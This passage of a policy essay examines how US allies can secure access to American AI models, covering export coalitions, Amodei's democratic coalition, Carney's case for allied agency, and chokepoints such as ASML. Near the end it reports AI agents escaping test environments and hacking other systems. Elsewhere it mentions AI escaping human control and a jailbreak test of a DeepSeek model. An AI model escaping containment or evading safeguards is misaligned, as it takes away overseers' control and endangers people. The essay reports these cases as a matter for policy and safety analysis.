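The two schemes overlap. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), signatories get a "concierge" service, but companies from outside the United States appear to be ineligible for the export programme. A related National Champions Initiative is meant to include partner countries' leading firms, though their access will depend largely on how generously Washington applies it. Sweden brought Ericsson, arguably the only competitor to China's Huawei in many telecoms markets, into the coalition and would presumably like the company's equipment included in the export packages.

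Suppose Greece, another signatory, bought a package for its hospitals with American chips in a data centre near Athens, an American cloud company to run it and one American developer's model. Greece might get cheaper finance and a working system sooner than the German hospital that buys its AI service alone. But the Commerce Department could still order the developer to withdraw the model, as it did in June. Greece would probably continue to owe money for the data centre, and replacing any part of the system could be slow because one group of companies had fitted all the parts together.

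Better design could reduce some of these risks. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, a report for the Foundation for American Innovation by Anton Leicht, Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar, describes how the United States could run a programme to promote AI exports to its allies. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, looks at the same trade from the buyer's side and distinguishes three levels of risk:

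1. The supplier raises prices or stops offering the full-powered model. The buyer can protect itself by making sure that its data centres and software work with models from several developers.
2. The supplier throttles access, perhaps because it wants the computing power for its own training runs. Nobody can stockpile AI as they might stockpile oil, so the buyer needs several sources, such as data centres at home, in Norway and in the Gulf.
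3. The supplier cuts the buyer off. No affordable contract removes this risk. A country can keep secure infrastructure for its most sensitive uses and, with close allies, maintain a weaker model to fall back on.

Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the developers that cover the governments' own use and set conditions for private buyers. The export programme could support this by favouring packages that accept rival models, which would deal with much of the first risk. American companies may resist, because a customer who can't easily leave is worth more to them. Leicht answers that allies who find the offer unacceptable will spend their money building their own models instead, and American exporters will lose the sale.

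Leicht calls a complete cut-off a nuclear option that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time. That may be true of a hostile cut-off of a whole economy, but the June order was far smaller, and five months later nine other governments still signed a new declaration with the United States in San Francisco. Buyers therefore have more reason to worry about a brief or partial withdrawal than a total embargo, because it would harm the United States much less.

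### Mutual gain or one-sided dependence

Helberg says that every member gains. He told the Washington Examiner that the coalition is "positive sum" and a "construction strategy" rather than a plan to contain China. In New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he warns that "dependency is vulnerability" and promises to compete with coercive systems "without becoming them".

This is convincing for minerals. Chinese restrictions can stop a factory in Nagoya or Stuttgart as easily as one in Texas, and no single ally has enough mines, refineries and customers to replace Chinese supply. If members agree to buy from one another's refineries even when Chinese prices fall, new plants could be worth building. Helberg estimated in January that the members accounted for roughly 76% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity, so they also have much to offer one another.

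It is less convincing on AI itself. Helberg told the Hudson Institute audience that American-led systems must become "the global default" and described Pax Silica as "an America strategy". It is reasonable for an American official to promote American products. But if the strategy succeeds, members will depend less on Chinese minerals and more on American models, and the declaration treats only the first of these dependences as a problem to solve together.

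Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, has warned that partners could end up in a one-sided dependency. Leicht thinks that joining is sensible and commits members to little. They can both be right, because signing the declaration and adopting American systems are separate steps. If Sweden signed but bought no American package, it would be about as dependent as before. Moving its hospitals onto a single American system would make it far more dependent, whether or not it had signed.

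## The arguments for American leadership and for allied agency

How much an ally should accept from Washington depends partly on how much it benefits from American leadership in AI. Supporters of that leadership think allies benefit a great deal, because China might otherwise have the strongest AI. Supporters of allied agency answer that no country should run its economy and defences on systems that another government can switch off.

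### The case for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a global coalition of democracies built around AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and published the essay in June 2026, the month in which the US government restricted the company's newest models. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 makes a similar case. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, have a narrower aim: they want the United States and its allies to assess the worst threats from AI together and prepare defences. The three works support this argument:

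1. Advanced AI may decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. Democracies must therefore stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China.
3. To stay ahead, they need to share the AI supply chain among themselves and close it to adversaries.
4. A coalition of sovereign states can do this, and its members will be better off inside it.

The works are less independent of one another than they look. Amodei thanks two of Zelikow's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his essay. His company, Anthropic, also sells the kind of American model that the coalition would spread.

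### How much power AI gives a country

Amodei thinks another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines 100 million such AI workers, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and other tasks. A country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

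In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal considers this possible but far from certain, since progress may need new breakthroughs or run into unexpected bottlenecks. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to a later essay by Amodei, Bauschard (2026) doubts that better models will translate into national power, since people still have to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the front. Bauschard also asks what a country should lead in, by how much and for how long. For example, the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China used AI in more factories and hospitals.

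Amodei's best reply is that the argument requires only a reasonable probability that AI will be decisive, and governments routinely prepare for less likely disasters. For hacking, he can also name a specific capability, as Bauschard demands. An attacker can use a model that finds software flaws almost immediately, without building new factories. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it. The case is weaker for drones. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

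If a three-year lead in AI would leave China helpless before the United States, it would also leave allies such as Germany helpless, with only American restraint to protect them.

### Why democracies should lead

Dictatorships have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could replace them. Amodei fears that such repression could become permanent. Anthropic points to Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

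Anthropic also argues for American leadership on safety grounds. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When the US government's testing centre used a common technique for getting past safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Laboratories in a close race also have reason to cut corners, so a comfortable lead could give American laboratories time to be careful.

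But Chinese leaders may see a comfortable American lead as a threat. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that they might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, if they thought American companies were about to reach human-level AI. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a large lead to deter aggression and make China more willing to negotiate. Nobody has good evidence for either view, but Japan and South Korea would be close to any war over Taiwan and would have little control over how large the American lead became or how Washington used it.

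American leadership also differs from leadership by democracies as a group. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the few laboratories at the frontier are all American, so other democracies lead only in the sense that their ally does. An American lead may still be much better for them than a Chinese one, but it gives them no control over the technology.

### Sharing the supply chain and closing it to rivals

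Amodei wants members of the coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and to deny both to adversaries. He calls the MATCH Act a good first step. The act would give allied governments a deadline to adopt American restrictions.

The United States could not close the chain alone, because allies and partners hold so much of it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that it could not build all the data centres alone either. They modelled the value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that how soon it could start running mattered most. A year's delay would cost an American site about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a year's delay would drop it to fifth, below Finland, Canada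 and India. Washington therefore has practical reasons to want allied land and power grids in the coalition.

Critics make two arguments against the policy of exclusion. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The small gap between Chinese and American models gives this argument some support, although defenders of the controls say leaks explain the gap. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a closed group is the wrong body to manage dangers that cross borders. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped human control, would threaten people whichever side their government was on.

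Ryan thinks managing these dangers takes verification and legitimacy. Inspectors have to see what is happening in the places where the risk is, and the people who must follow the rules need to have helped write them. A coalition will struggle with both, since it can hardly inspect laboratories in a country it is trying to cut off from chips. Ryan prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included rivals as well as friends. He also observes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences.

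The main reply, from Zelikow and colleagues, is that universal controls have mostly worked badly. Ryan partly agrees. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI early, while Zelikow and colleagues conclude that governments should not wait for everyone to agree.

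Zelikow and colleagues avoid some of the conflict by proposing several groups. A small circle, starting with Britain and the United States, would work on threats in secret. A larger group would bring together the countries that supply AI hardware, and China could join it if it set up a safety institute. A scientific panel that already includes China would continue. Ryan's objection therefore holds against a coalition that tries to do everything, but not against allies working together on defence. It is also stronger against Amodei, who wants to make staying outside "less and less attractive", than against Zelikow and colleagues, who call it unwise to formalise a division between "haves" and "have nots".

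### "Full authority over its own affairs"

Amodei's proposal offers members substantial benefits: chips, faster approval of new medicines, shared intelligence, joint cyber defence and help coordinating their response to job losses. He also writes that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This is the essay's most important sentence for an ally, but nothing else in the proposal secures that authority.

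The essay describes no treaty, voting rule, court or procedure for leaving. Members would have to meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards for civil liberties. Amodei does not say who would decide whether Hungary or India met them. The United States would probably make the final decision, because it would supply most of the chips and all the leading models.

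The promise to share covers chips and chipmaking equipment but does not mention access to models. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei asks for a government power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. He wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he does not give allied governments a part in deciding when to use the power. If Washington reversed the release of a model that Canadian hospitals relied on, Canada would get no more notice than any other customer.

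The coalition is supposed to attract members by increasing the disadvantages of being outside it, so a government that left over a policy disagreement would face those disadvantages too. It would still have the full legal right to leave, but little practical ability to do so.

In Amodei's defense, a short essay is not a draft treaty, and NATO's members remain sovereign although one of them is far stronger than the rest. But NATO has a treaty and decides by consensus, and Amodei could have said that he wanted something similar. Without such terms, "full authority" can only mean that the coalition would not be a government above its members. They would keep the equal legal status they already have, but might gain no agency.

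Amodei's own reasoning suggests that allies need more. He worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants "checks and balances on each". He also proposes that anyone facing adverse action by the government should have access to AI as capable as the government's. These checks all protect people inside a country. It is hard to see why a strong state would need them when dealing with its own citizens but not with a weaker ally.

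Zelikow and colleagues are franker about how American laws could work against allies. They expect laws such as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict the sharing of military technology, to obstruct work with allies. They also explain that the president could use the Defense Production Act to claim the output of chip companies such as Nvidia for American defence work. Allies could then be the last to receive their chips, even if they belonged to the coalition. But Zelikow and colleagues also argue that treating allies as partners serves American interests. The best researchers come from many countries, and enough of them must believe that their work makes many countries safer, not just one.

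### The case for allied agency

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has made the most prominent case for middle powers. In his January speech, *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that great powers had begun to use economic integration as a weapon. He argued that a country that bargains alone with a much stronger one takes what it is offered and competes with its neighbours to be the most obliging, which he called "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies.

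Brookings draws the line in a similar place. Middle powers cannot avoid depending on foreign AI, in its view, but they can try to keep that dependence from turning into subordination. Put as an argument, the case runs as follows:

1. If a country relies on AI that another state can switch off, its policies are exposed to that state's politics.
2. Assurances from one American administration do not bind the next.
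3. An ally therefore needs independent means or rights that it can enforce.

Governments were acting on this before the order of June 12. In early June the European Commission announced a plan to reduce dependence on American technology, and Canada published its own a day later (PYMNTS, *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026). Carney warned the same week that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians (ABC News, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*, 2026). He was mild about the order itself, saying that "nobody has done anything wrong", but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it did not learn from the experience and diversify (Gillies, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*, 2026).

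### Exposure to someone else's politics

*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples from related technologies. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea. Ukraine had no standing to overrule him. In 2026, at the White House's request, the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing most images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, which affected customers everywhere.

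Gupta also describes a "soft" kill switch. A supplier could slow a model down, make it slightly less accurate or quietly replace it with an older version, and the customer might never be able to prove it. Gupta presents this as a possibility and gives no example of a supplier doing it to an ally.

A country that uses an AI model running on the supplier's servers can lose access within hours. This is a more immediate risk than the exposure that arguably comes with buying any complex equipment. When India bought Rafale fighter jets, for example, France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to integrate its own weapons, but the jets would still fly the day after a dispute between the two countries.

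Another objection is that Carney is worried about the wrong party. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private firms rather than states are writing the rules of AI. Segal thinks a large technology company could cut a weaker country off from models or data in a dispute over tax or content rules. If so, allies are exposed to companies as well as states, but Carney's argument needs only one of these risks. The risk from companies does complicate the remedy, because a promise from Washington to permit exports would not oblige a company to keep selling.

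In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), Ross Douthat writes that the US government would control the "on-off switch" for economies built on American models. He also gives reasons for calm, which are that ordinary trade may continue much as before, Europe may keep leverage through other technologies, and open models may remain competitive. These are good reasons to think a country could survive this dependence, but it would have to start preparing before it knew whether these things would happen.

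### Promises and changes of government

The worry about American assurances has a close precedent in nuclear history. Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration afterwards unless both sides decided to end it. Congress ended most of it in 1946. Zelikow and colleagues recount that the relationship eventually recovered, and that Eisenhower then moved towards sharing more nuclear technology with allies, while Kennedy retreated from it.

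The United States resumed close cooperation with Britain in 1958, the year after Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb. This suggests that an ally with its own capability can regain cooperation that a signed promise failed to protect. But the Soviet Union had also launched the first satellite in 1957, and the United States badly wanted scientific help.

AI policy has changed faster. The Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's tiers for chip exports within four months. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht says the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States may be the closest thing to the agreements allies need, and regrets that it has stalled.

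Changes of government can also help allies, as the end of the chip tiers helped Poland. Other democracies also change course after elections, and China can do so at any time. But even favourable changes make it harder for allies to plan, because a hospital's record system or a fighter jet stays in use for longer than any president stays in office.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, goes further. He wrote it just after the June order, which he saw as cutting allies off as an unintended side effect of American domestic policy. In his view, neither interdependence nor economic incentives truly bind an administration that acts like this, so allies cannot count on it to keep even its own promises. He may be generalising too far from a few dramatic weeks, but an assurance gives allies little protection if the officials making a decision don't remember it.

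### America's interest in foreign customers

Supporters of American leadership can reply that Washington would hurt itself by abusing its position. Segal warns that if American officials politicise their relationship with AI companies, foreign partners will mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. Carney similarly predicts that great powers cannot keep extracting money from their relationships, because allies will diversify.

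This commercial pressure is real, but it works slowly. An official who fears a security breach is unlikely to be thinking about cloud sales in Denmark three years later. The pressure also depends on which company would lose business. Leicht thinks that Nvidia has much more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic has, which would mean that commercial interest protects an ally's access to chips better than its access to models. And while demand for computing power exceeds supply, an American company that loses one foreign customer can sell the capacity to another. An ally can probably rely on commercial interest to prevent a long, hostile cut-off, but not to give it priority over other customers.

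### Dependence on China

A country that distrusts Washington could turn to Beijing, but supporters of American leadership argue that it would regret doing so. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba spread cheap data centres across poorer markets, which gives the Chinese leadership considerable influence there.

Gupta sees less difference between the United States and China as suppliers. China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help the security services when asked, and American companies also have trouble resisting their own government. But American companies can challenge their government in court. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company sued and won a preliminary injunction in California, although an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation in a parallel case. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing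 the same. Foreign customers of American companies also benefit from a free press and a Congress that can call officials to testify, even though neither was designed to protect them.

China attracts partners mainly with its open-weight models, but Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories now tend to withhold their best models. Brookings, which has reservations about American policy, expects regulators and insurers in many countries to reject Chinese control systems for power grids and hospitals, whatever the price. Leicht also thinks the United States should remain the preferred partner despite the recent turmoil.

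For a democratic ally, depending on China would be worse in most respects than depending on the United States. This is a good reason to choose American suppliers, but it doesn't justify choosing them unconditionally. It also weakens the ally's bargaining position, since Washington only has to offer slightly better terms than Beijing. In Anthropic's good scenario, Chinese firms compete for customers in just a few autocracies, so allies would have no second supplier they could threaten to switch to.

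Anthropic's reasoning about Huawei also applies to the United States. If hosting a country's AI gives Beijing influence over that country, it must give Washington influence too. The paper recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure" to keep China out. This argument depends mostly on the infrastructure being trustworthy, and allies want more than reassurance that it is.

### The danger of spreading powerful models

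If allies responded by building their own frontier models, more organisations would have systems that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The risk is greatest with open-weight models. Zelikow and colleagues stress that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that its developer can never recall the model after releasing it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht gives two reasons why Washington would resist allied plans to release models close to the frontier. Terrorists and hostile governments could use the models, and American companies would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it. Since the first concern is everyone's safety and the second is American revenue, an ally would be right to ask which one motivated a particular objection.

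An allied laboratory that kept its model closed would be one more target for thieves, but not obviously a worse one than another laboratory in California. Giving allies enforceable rights to use a well-protected American model avoids this problem, because it doesn't create another dangerous system. If safety is the main worry, supporters of American leadership should be the most eager to grant these rights.

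### Leicht's case against the sovereignty reflex

Leicht makes the most practical objection to independent means in *Import Imperatives*, arguing that countries need the best AI available and mostly cannot build it. Firms with weaker models may lose to foreign competitors. Ministries may receive more AI-written legal challenges and applications than they can process, and defenders may face attackers with better tools. In this view, a government that insists on home-grown models out of pride will leave its country further behind.

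Leicht thinks that sponsoring a second-rate national developer is especially risky because it fails slowly. The government keeps hearing that the project is going well and waits another year. To create demand, it may then push its ministries and companies to use the inferior product. His example is the French civil service, where meetings supposedly begin with five minutes of trying to log in to the official replacement for Zoom.

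*The Moonshot* argues that other countries gain little from building a model that trails the frontier by a few months. If Washington restricts access to frontier models, the trailing model won't be enough to protect them, and if it doesn't, they can buy the better one. The essay says the only independence worth having would come from a frontier project costing about $500 billion over four years, which Leicht doubts governments will pay for. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj admires the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

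The dilemma leaves out the situation that allies have faced, in which access disappears for a few weeks or for some users. A hospital that loses its main model for 18 days would be much better off with a mediocre one than with none. Leicht accepts this elsewhere, since *Import Imperatives* recommends that close allies share a weaker model as a fallback. His objection is strong against governments that make people use a worse product every day, but not against those that keep one in reserve.

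Carney and Brookings do not call for self-sufficiency either. Carney said that "a world of fortresses will be poorer" and wants countries to share the cost of resilience. Brookings would have countries keep American suppliers and even use Chinese open models where that is safe.

A harder problem is how Washington would react to a joint project. Brookings points out that the phrase "duplicative initiatives" in the State Department's draft letter is broad enough to cover a project by Japan, South Korea and Europe that had nothing to do with Beijing. If Washington read it that way, an ally might lose some American access because it had prepared to do without it. That would make independence harder to achieve and confirm the allies' concern about their exposure.

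### Where the two sides really disagree

Amodei, Brookings and Leicht all think that AI could determine a country's wealth and power. If AI progress slowed sharply, the arguments for American leadership and for allied agency would both weaken, because a Chinese lead would be less dangerous and being cut off by the United States would be less painful.

They disagree much more about whether to trust Washington. Leicht's two essays come close to a controlled comparison on this question, because they share almost every other assumption, including that the best models will be very valuable. *Import Imperatives* assumes that a country can make a dependable deal with the Americans, and advises it to buy from them. *The Moonshot* assumes that it can't, and concludes that it needs a frontier model of its own. Amodei's coalition also requires allies to trust the United States, since he proposes nothing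 to stop it from withholding what it promised to share.

Evidence can, in principle, change people's minds about trust. A few years of prompt warnings and kept promises would weaken the case for costly backups, while another sudden order would strengthen it. But some disagreement would remain. Carney wanted to diversify even though he thought nobody had done anything wrong, which suggests that he objects to the exposure itself. Someone who cares only about results will spend up to the expected cost of a cut-off on independence, but someone who thinks citizens should control what their own government can do will spend more. No forecast of American behaviour can show that the extra spending is a mistake.

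Neither value requires an ally to reject American leadership. Canada could support strict controls on China and buy American models while insisting on advance notice, limits on when Washington may withdraw the models, and an outside judge for disputes. The United States would lose some freedom to act alone in an emergency, which is a real drawback when a model is dangerous. Amodei doesn't say whether he would accept that. His coalition would need to address the question early, because the other members will have less to bargain with as the American lead grows.

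## Leverage from supply chains, markets and mutual dependence

An ally has leverage when Washington changes a decision, or never takes it, because of what the ally could do in return. Policy papers often advise allies to use their positions in the supply chain and their value as customers to get secure access to models. The best-documented negotiation of this kind, between Washington and the Dutch government over the machine maker ASML, suggests that this is much harder than it looks from a map of the supply chain.

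### Conditions for a usable chokepoint

A company that nobody can do without does not automatically give its government power over anyone. Four conditions have to hold:

1. There are few substitutes. If customers can buy the part elsewhere, the supplier simply loses sales.
2. Replacement is slow. A customer with large stocks, or with another supplier that can expand in six months, will wait.
3. The government can direct the firm. It needs legal authority over exports, and the firm must not rely on parts that the other side controls.
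4. The government can bear the cost. This includes lost sales, damage to other allies and whatever the stronger state does in response.

In *Technological Chokepoints*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) use similar tests to judge how exposed a country is, including how few suppliers it has and how long a replacement would take. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, puts more weight on losses in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, arguing that the stronger state must lose more than the weaker one and that the weaker one must be able to withstand escalation for as long as it matters.

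The main allied positions score roughly as follows:

| Position | Few substitutes | Slow replacement | Government can direct the firm | Tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | Yes, for extreme ultraviolet | Yes, probably a decade or more | Partly, because key parts are American | Doubtful |
| Taiwanese fabrication | Yes | Yes, several years | Largely | No, because Taiwan needs American protection |
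| South Korean memory | Partly, because Micron is American | Yes, a few years | Probably | Doubtful |
| Japanese materials | Mostly | Partly, months to years | Yes | Doubtful |
| Sites and energy for data centres | No | Partly, often a year or more | Yes, through permits and the grid | Yes, but local users suffer too |

### What ASML did for the Dutch

ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as an ally could have. Its machines produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to 220,000°C. Only Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors. The most often cited alternative, stamping the pattern onto the wafer, has not worked for the most advanced chips because the stamps wear out.

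China has managed without these machines, but less efficiently. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites estimates that an advanced process at SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that uses older equipment, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and that as few as a fifth of the chips work. The think tank ORF Middle East concludes from China's experience that sustained investment can get around a chokepoint. The United States could presumably fund such an effort too.

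The Dutch government's control over ASML is also weaker than it looks, because the US government could stop production about as easily. The Dutch government can refuse export licences, but an ASML subsidiary makes the light source in San Diego, another makes inspection tools in San Jose, and the company builds its extreme ultraviolet machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their governments' talks in 2022–2024, when the United States wanted the Netherlands to restrict sales of immersion lithography machines to China. Some of what happened suggests the Dutch had leverage. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which an American official called a "down payment". The Dutch controls came months later, and in the meantime the Dutch manufacturer ASML shipped enough machines to China to raise the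 country's share of its sales from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

The officials' own accounts are evidence against this. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans learned how much ASML was shipping. Washington could have applied American law to the company from the start, which one official called a "pistol on the table". Officials held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they feared that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

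Former officials may be reluctant to admit that the Netherlands worried them. The Dutch also never made an open threat, so the interviews are evidence only about an unspoken one. Still, goodwill seems to have protected the Dutch better than ASML's monopoly did, and an administration that cares less about alliances would not feel the same restraint. A commentary from Bond University in Australia argues that the United States does not control the most important lever in the contest over chips. That is true of ASML's finished machines, but much less so of the parts inside them.

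A Dutch embargo meant to slow American AI would also first hurt two other partners of the United States, because ASML sells most of its best machines to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

A halt in production at TSMC would hurt American AI faster than a halt at any other foreign supplier. Taiwan's government could hardly threaten one, because it relies on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces, to deter China. TSMC still gives Taiwan an advantage, because the United States has its own reason to keep the company's factories in Taiwan out of Chinese hands. TSMC's new factories in Arizona will gradually weaken that reason.

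If the United States had a dispute with South Korea over high-bandwidth memory, Micron would gain orders but could not quickly replace both Korean makers, because new memory factories take years to build.

Japan has already tried this kind of pressure on another American ally. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began to require individual licences for sales of photoresist and two other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, their government paid for the development of local substitutes, and Japan lifted the requirement in 2023. The Japanese government does have firm control of at least one supplier, because a state-backed fund has owned JSR, one of the three big photoresist makers, since 2024. But the dispute with South Korea suggests that direct control of supply isn't enough if the customer has stockpiles and a government willing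 to pay for alternatives.

### Land, electricity and industrial data

Chatham House counts cheap, reliable energy as a growing advantage for middle powers that have it. But an American company looking for electricity can choose among many countries, so any one of them can offer little beyond speed. A host country has more leverage once the data centre is running, because the owner can't move the building and the host controls the grid connection. Even then, cutting the power would hurt local customers, and the owner could shift much of the work elsewhere.

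Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, nevertheless recommends that allies host data centres. It also wants allies to use American AI widely and invest in its developers, because cutting them off would then cost those companies more.

Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that advice like this increases dependence. Caffarra, an economist with long experience of competition cases, is replying to Leicht's proposal that European manufacturers combine their industrial data and expertise with American models, so that each side needs the other. Caffarra expects the result to be "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory", with the American companies controlling the combined system and taking most of the profit.

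The objection is strongest for data that a manufacturer hands over all at once. ASML can stop delivering machines, but a German carmaker cannot take back records that an American company has already used to train a model. The carmaker has a little more leverage with fresh data from a running production line, because it can stop the supply.

### Four futures

How much any of these positions is worth depends on how badly an ally needs American models. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, reduce that question to two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment published in October, combines the two into four scenarios:

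| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Large amounts of compute produce dramatic gains, developers learn to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. The US government then has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models. Allies may lobby for tiered access, especially for their government agencies, but the public would have very limited access to the most powerful systems. The paper says the best option for some middle powers is a position in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

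The names of the other three scenarios suggest different priorities:

- Tiered Access: the best models are worth having, but slow progress leaves time to negotiate. An ally would concentrate on qualifying for a high tier, for example by improving the security of its data centres.
- Transform or Die: nearly everyone can get a model close to the best, and the economy changes very quickly. The danger is that companies and ministries adapt too slowly, and a hold over memory chips does not help with that.
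- Adopt for Advantage: good models are cheap and improve gradually. A country gains by putting them to use before its competitors do, and it has little reason to fear a cut-off.

The variables are related, since training on enormous amounts of compute could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world may also move from one scenario to another. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore look for strategies that would work in several scenarios. They consider supply chain leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. They advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes, but not to wait for certainty. They point out that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

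Late 2026 does not fit neatly into one of the four boxes. Progress is fast, but the best open-weight model trails the frontier by only about three months. That gap matters little to a hospital that summarises patient records, but it could be decisive for a cyber agency trying to find software flaws before an attacker does. The same country may therefore be in Transform or Die for most of its economy and in Chokepoint World for its defences.

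The advice to seek chokepoints is weakest when allies would need leverage most, which is if the United States has a large and growing lead in AI. It would then have more ways to retaliate, and could perhaps use AI to replace allied suppliers sooner. Forethought also expects allied leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Allies therefore have reason to use their leverage early to obtain written commitments, rather than save it for a crisis. But governments may not see the need in time. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate the scope and speed of AI progress and are damaging their positions as a result.

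### The European market

The European Union has a different kind of power, because companies must follow its rules to sell to its customers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues compared, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

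The Commission may soon use these powers against Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known American developers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to Reuters (2026). Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) noted that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

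The power to evaluate models could let the Commission's own experts examine a model's dangers, so the EU would not have to learn about them from the supplier or the American government. Allies lacked this information in June, but they also did not know what Washington planned to do about the model, which an evaluation would not have revealed.

The Commission's power to restrict a model is much less useful against an American cut-off. Once Washington has withdrawn a model, the Commission has nothing left to restrict, and a ban before then would deprive Europe of the access it fears losing. A fine would fall on a developer that may have opposed the American order. The AI Act also allows fines only for breaches of the Act, so a fine imposed to retaliate against Washington would probably not survive in court.

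Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that European rules mostly don't shape models sold elsewhere, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate European version would cost too much. Both may be right about different duties, because varying safety training from one market to another costs much more than varying a risk report.

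The same paper summarises Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The December cases should provide better evidence than either opinion, particularly if Washington responds with trade measures.

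Few countries have a large enough market to exert this kind of leverage alone. Britain accounts for only about 3% of world demand for cloud services, according to Sim and colleagues, and fewer than 1% of its cloud customers change provider in a year. American companies can therefore be fairly confident of keeping their British customers.

### A confrontation over memory chips

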